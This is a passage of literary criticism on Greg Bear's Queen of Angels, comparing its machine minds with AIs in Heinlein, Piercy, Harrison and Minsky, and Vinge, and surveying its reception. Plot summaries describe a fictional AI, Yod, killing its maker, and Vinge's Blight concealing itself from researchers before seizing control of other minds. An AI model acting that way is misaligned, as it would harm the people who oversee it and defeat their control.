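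Reviewers disagree more about whether the structure of Slant is worth the effort than about its ideas. Agapow, who liked the book, counts eight significant points of view and says that the plot is only just starting after 150 pages. Roddy's storyline suffers in particular because it shares the novel with a failing marriage, a fading pornography star and a murder investigation.

### Thinkers in the linked books

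Bear set four other novels in the same future, and three of them add to the history of its thinkers. The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction calls the whole sequence "Quantum Logic". In *Heads* (1990), researchers on the Moon try to reach absolute zero with the help of a thinker that reasons in quantum logic. The book also features a store of frozen heads, one of which may belong to the founder of a manipulative sect, so Bear had already combined thinkers and the frozen dead seven years before Omphalos. *Moving Mars* (1993) is set in the late 22nd century, about 125 years after *Queen of Angels*. True AI is by then an established product of nanotechnology, and the plot centers on politics between Mars and Earth.

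*Mariposa* (2009), the sequel to Bear's thriller *Quantico* (2005), introduces Jones, which Robohub's *Science fiction (Part 2) with Greg Bear* (2010) describes as an early Mind Design AI that leads to those in the other books. Wright dates the novel's events to about 2019, and Bear, in a reply, called his detective work "pretty amazing". Jones has a secret way into the computers of the Talos Corporation, a security contractor planning to black out the eastern United States, and it helps the FBI stop the attack. Roddy also breaks into Jill's system, but Jones uses the same ability to help stop an attack, so Bear does not treat it as evil in itself.

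Atkins could ask Jill what she meant by "I", but her forerunner, Jones, is mute, so he could have judged it only by its actions.

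## The novel among other AI fiction of the early 1990s

Jill also owes something to Mike, the self-aware computer in Robert Heinlein's *The Moon Is a Harsh Mistress* (1966), according to a profile of Bear from the Lifeboat Foundation, a nonprofit concerned with catastrophic risks from technology. This claim is second-hand, but the resemblance is easy to see. Lilley wrote in a review of *Slant* that Heinlein's readers would recognise its self-aware AIs, as well as the breakaway state of Green Idaho and the secret society waiting for a corrupt world to end.

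### What Bear took from Heinlein's Mike

Heinlein's story takes place in the 2070s on the Moon, which Earth uses as a penal colony. Mike is the main computer of the Lunar Authority, which governs the colony, and engineers keep adding hardware to him so that he can do more jobs. The narrator, Mannie, says that a human brain has about ten billion neurons. Mike becomes self-aware when he has one and a half times that number of electronic equivalents. Mannie, who repairs him, already knows this when the novel opens and treats him as a friend. Mannie's first job in the book is to find out why Mike issued a janitor an absurdly large paycheque, and he learns that Mike did it as a joke.

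Mike mostly wants company, and someone to tell him which of his jokes are funny. When Mannie's friends plan a revolt, he joins in, runs their communications, invents a human leader for them and aims the rocks they throw at Earth. After Earth bombs the Moon, the computer still works, but Mike no longer answers, and Mannie never learns why. In EnderW24's forum thread *The Moon is a Harsh Mistress*, one reader finds it too convenient that the machine loses its sentience just when the plot no longer needs it. Another thinks it may be the saddest moment in Heinlein, since a computer person ought to be immortal.

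Bear kept Heinlein's working computer that becomes a person and the human friend who talks to it, and he made AXIS lonely, as Mike is in *The Moon Is a Harsh Mistress*. He changed the cause of self-awareness. In Heinlein's novel, a machine with enough connected parts becomes a person, but Jill's intelligence alone does not give her a self. Bear also set a stricter standard of proof. Mannie is satisfied by talking with Mike and declines to argue about whether a machine can "really" be self-aware, while Atkins questions Jill about her choice of words and tells her that her apparent self-awareness is a false alarm.

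Heinlein's novel ends with a capable computer on the Moon that is apparently not self-aware, and Jill is in roughly the same condition when *Queen of Angels* opens.

### Three novels of 1991 and 1992

Marge Piercy's *He, She and It* (1991) is set in the mid-21st century in Tikva, a free Jewish town in a world run by corporations. Avram, a scientist, builds an artificial man called Yod to defend the town, although machines in human form are illegal. Nine earlier models failed. Malkah, an older programmer, has given Yod a need for closeness to balance his capacity for violence. Her granddaughter Shira teaches him how to behave among people and becomes his lover.

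The townspeople come to see Yod as a person by living alongside him, and then argue about whether he is a citizen and should earn wages. He wants to be with Shira and to stop being a weapon. Avram orders him to blow himself up among the leaders of a hostile corporation. Yod obeys, but he has also rigged Avram's laboratory to explode, and the explosion kills Avram. In a last message, Yod explains that a weapon should not be conscious. Shira could try to rebuild him but decides not to.

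The science fiction writer Harry Harrison wrote *The Turing Option* (1992) with Minsky, whose theory of mind resembles Burke's. Their hero, Brian Delaney, has just built the first true AI when thieves steal it and shoot him in the head. A surgeon uses an implanted computer to reconnect his damaged brain, and he has to invent the machine again. This time he builds Sven, a robot whose mind he assembles from many small agents. Brian has little trouble recognising what Sven is, because he designed the parts and can examine them. Sven mostly wants to help Brian, and helps him escape from the soldiers guarding him. The danger in the book comes from people who want to own the invention.

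Vernor Vinge's *A Fire Upon the Deep* (1992) is much more frightening. In Vinge's galaxy, physical law limits how intelligent anything can be, and the limit rises with distance from the centre. Human researchers working near the edge open an ancient archive and run the programs they find there. They think they are in control, but a mind is forming in the system and hiding from them, and most of them die when it shows itself. This mind, the Blight, wants power over every other mind and turns whole civilisations into its instruments. People can't control it. It dies only because a second ancient program, which a few researchers had carried away, extends the region of low intelligence outwards to cover it, along with a great many innocent worlds.

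| Machine mind | How it arises | How people recognise it | What it wants | Can people control it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mike (1966) | His hardware passes a threshold | Mannie talks and jokes with him | Company | His owners can't; his friends ask him nicely |
| AXIS (1990) | Its mission fails and leaves it alone | Old messages and a simulation | To find other minds | No, it is light-years away |
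| Jill (1990) | She works to understand AXIS | Atkins questions her | To understand selfhood | Nobody needs to try |
| Yod (1991) | Avram and Malkah design him | They live with him | Love, and an end to being a weapon | Partly; he obeys, but kills his maker |
| Sven (1992) | Brian assembles it from agents | Brian knows its parts | To help Brian | Mostly, through cooperation |
| The Blight (1992) | Researchers run an ancient program | Too late | Power over all minds | No |

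Other writers of the period also imagined a mind as a crowd. Sven has such a mind, and so do Vinge's Tines, doglike aliens who are intelligent only in packs. Four to eight animals, linked by sound, make up one person, who changes when a member dies and another takes its place. Burke's psychology also divides the mind into parts, but in the Tines those parts are separate animals. Bear was also not alone in giving the machine a teacher. Shira teaches Yod much as Atkins teaches Jill, and as Jill tries to teach Roddy in *Slant*.

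In Piercy's novel, and in Harrison and Minsky's, a well-designed mind has a self as part of the design, and the characters argue about who owns it or what it deserves. Vinge's Blight seems to acquire intelligence and ambition together. Only Bear asks why a machine that can solve almost any problem should have a self at all, and only Jill can report that she lacks one. *Queen of Angels* offers much less than the other books on the question of control, because nobody in it has to restrain a machine. Bear did not take up that problem properly until he invented Roddy.

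### A switch or a dial

*Transparent Minds in Science Fiction* (Matthews, 2023) surveys how fictional minds wake up. Its chapter on awakenings does not discuss Bear, but its questions apply well to AXIS and Jill.

He begins by asking whether consciousness appears suddenly or by degrees. On the first view, a developing brain becomes conscious when it reaches a tipping point. On the second, every living thing is conscious to some degree, and one version of this view separates consciousness into levels, from unreflective experience up to the awareness of a being that remembers its own life. Mike clearly fits the first view. AXIS better fits the version with levels, since it would start with unreflective experience, including its loneliness, and reach the higher level late.

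Jill's self-awareness is harder to classify as all-or-nothing or a matter of degree. Atkins treats it as all-or-nothing, but the false alarm makes more sense if it comes in degrees, since a partly self-aware mind might well be unsure what to report. Matthews cites a similar uncertainty in Hiroshi Yamamoto's *The Stories of Ibis*, whose robot heroine cannot tell when she first realised that "I" was more than a pronoun and referred to her, the one thinking it. Atkins was trying to make the same distinction when he asked Jill whether she was using a figure of speech.

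In Matthews's view, the discovery of a purpose is the most common link between these fictional awakenings. In Stanisław Lem's story "The Mask", a robot assassin gains a will of its own by doubting the purpose its makers gave it. AXIS, by contrast, never doubts its purpose, but its mission fails. Matthews also mentions Minsky's suggestion that consciousness helps a mind resolve failures and inconsistencies, which explains AXIS's case better.

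Other minds matter in many of Matthews's examples too. Elefsis, the AI in Catherynne Valente's *Silently and Very Fast*, has its first feeling when it senses other AIs on a network it isn't allowed to join. It wants to reach them, and later turns to a child in its host family instead. AXIS has much the same wish but no child to turn to. The closest parallel is Olaf Stapledon's *Star Maker* (1937), in which the great nebulae become dimly conscious and long for union with one another, but the expansion of the universe carries them apart and their isolation returns them to unconsciousness. Isolation seems instead to make AXIS self-aware, though AXIS breaks down so soon that this difference may not last long.

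The point in Matthews's chapter most useful for understanding Jill comes from neuroscience. The brain keeps an internal record of its own actions to tell them apart from outside events, which is why people can't tickle themselves. Some researchers see the roots of consciousness in this record. Jill faces an unusual version of the same problem because she runs a complete simulation of AXIS inside herself. If the simulation despairs, she has to keep its despair separate from her own feelings, and a mind that does this reliably already distinguishes itself from others. Keeping track of which feelings are hers would give Jill a route to self-awareness that doesn't require grief, though most of the novel's readers have preferred to explain her self-awareness through grief.

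Matthews also discusses Peter Watts's *Blindsight* (2006), in which self-awareness is a useless by-product of intelligence that wastes effort on modelling itself. In his reply to Horner from the same year, Bear agrees that intelligence doesn't require self-awareness but argues that social life does.

### The reception of *Queen of Angels*

In 1991 the novel was a finalist for the Hugo Award, the John W. Campbell Memorial Award and the Locus Award, but won none. The other Hugo finalists included two more books with machine or planetary minds, Dan Simmons's *The Fall of Hyperion* and David Brin's *Earth*. Cook preferred Bear's book to Brin's because he thought *Earth* tried to predict the near future and would soon seem dated, while Bear concentrated on what self-awareness is and its moral consequences.

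Much of the press coverage was favorable. *Locus* marked the novel "Highly recommended" in two listings. Bear's website quotes *The New York Times Book Review* as saying that it "succeeds on virtually every level", though an excerpt chosen for publicity reveals little about the reviewer's reasons.

John Clute, probably the most substantial critic to have written about *Queen of Angels*, discussed it in his entry on Bear in *The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction*. He found it "ultimately more interesting" than *The Forge of God* and its sequel, though he granted that some readers thought it congested. He argued that most writers of science-heavy fiction fail because they assume that plasma physics is harder to understand than people, and that Bear's books of the later 1980s had avoided this mistake. Agapow dated the improvement slightly later, to *Queen of Angels*. He thought Bear's work had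 big ideas and bad characterisation before that book and told more personal stories after it. Kirkus Reviews disagreed, complaining that the book had no recognisable characters.

Clute also sensed a transformation approaching in all the storylines, as if the novel were one moment in an epic that would end with the total victory of information. That reading fits the nanotechnology but not AXIS, which collects a great deal of information about its planet and still despairs.

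### Do the storylines belong together?

The most common objection is to the novel's structure. Kirkus Reviews saw many impressive parts that did not add up to a whole. Publishers Weekly thought each storyline was absorbing but blamed the weak ending on Bear's failure to connect them. Wexelblat argued that AXIS and the other additional threads create false tension because their suspense has nothing to do with the murders. *People* magazine, in a line quoted by Tor Publishing Group, called the novel's vision of the future "cohesive", but that describes the imagined future, not the plot.

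The usual defence is that the storylines share a subject. Nanson calls it the ghost in the machine, meaning the question of whether people have souls, and thinks Bear approaches it from every direction. Cook goes further and calls the inquiry into AXIS's intelligence the fulcrum of the main story. This is wrong as a description of the plot, because Choy would have gone to Hispaniola, and Burke into Goldsmith's mind, even if the probe had never sent a message.

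A better argument for keeping AXIS and Jill in the book is that they change what a reader can conclude about Goldsmith. Jill lacks a self for most of the novel and harms nobody, so even if Goldsmith's self is missing, that cannot be enough to explain why he killed. Something else in him, such as his father's abuse or whatever took over his mind, must have mattered too. The murder plot has no other character who could show this. Wexelblat's complaint about suspense is still valid, since a reader waiting to find out what happens to Choy learns nothing about it from the Alpha Centauri scenes.

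Ken Lake gave the novel a hostile review in the winter of 1990–91 in *Vector*, the journal of the British Science Fiction Association. He found it "singularly opaque" and said the early pages needed a notepad and pencil. He also described the probe as exploring a dead civilisation, though the structures on B-2 turn out to be natural, so he either missed the solution or never reached it. The typography irritated him most, and he could not make sense of it, though it is the best evidence of the novel's unity. Stray capital I's appear throughout the closing text, and the last page consists mostly of hundreds of them, arranged in the shape of one large I.

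Lake admitted that the significance of the large I made of many small ones escaped him, but it is not very obscure. The same stroke can be read as the digit 1, which fills the binary date 11111111111, and as the word that Atkins would not let Jill use without an explanation. The design is also a fair picture of the self in Burke's theory. The page therefore connects the calendar, the machines and the psychology, though a reader who has been waiting for the plots to meet may still feel cheated.

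### Influence on people who think about AI

The novel's documented influence is slight. In September 1996, it came up on the mailing list of the Extropians, a group of technological optimists who discussed AI, life extension and the redesign of human beings, in a thread originally titled "Brain Hackers". Kevin Kennedy offered *Queen of Angels* as an example of a system for exploring the subconscious. He found its scientific justification weak but the book a good read. Broderick replied that it was wonderful and passed on Bear's remark about Jung.

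The exchange shows that people with a serious interest in future minds knew the novel and used it as a reference point, but not that it changed anyone's view of AI. They were discussing the Country of the Mind, not AXIS or Jill. A decade later, in the discussion that Horner had started, an admiring reader who signed himself Rouald Laurenson told Bear that his fiction made him a considerable contributor to the "big questions" about minds and free will. Laurenson named Jill among the characters in *Slant* whose changes he had enjoyed.
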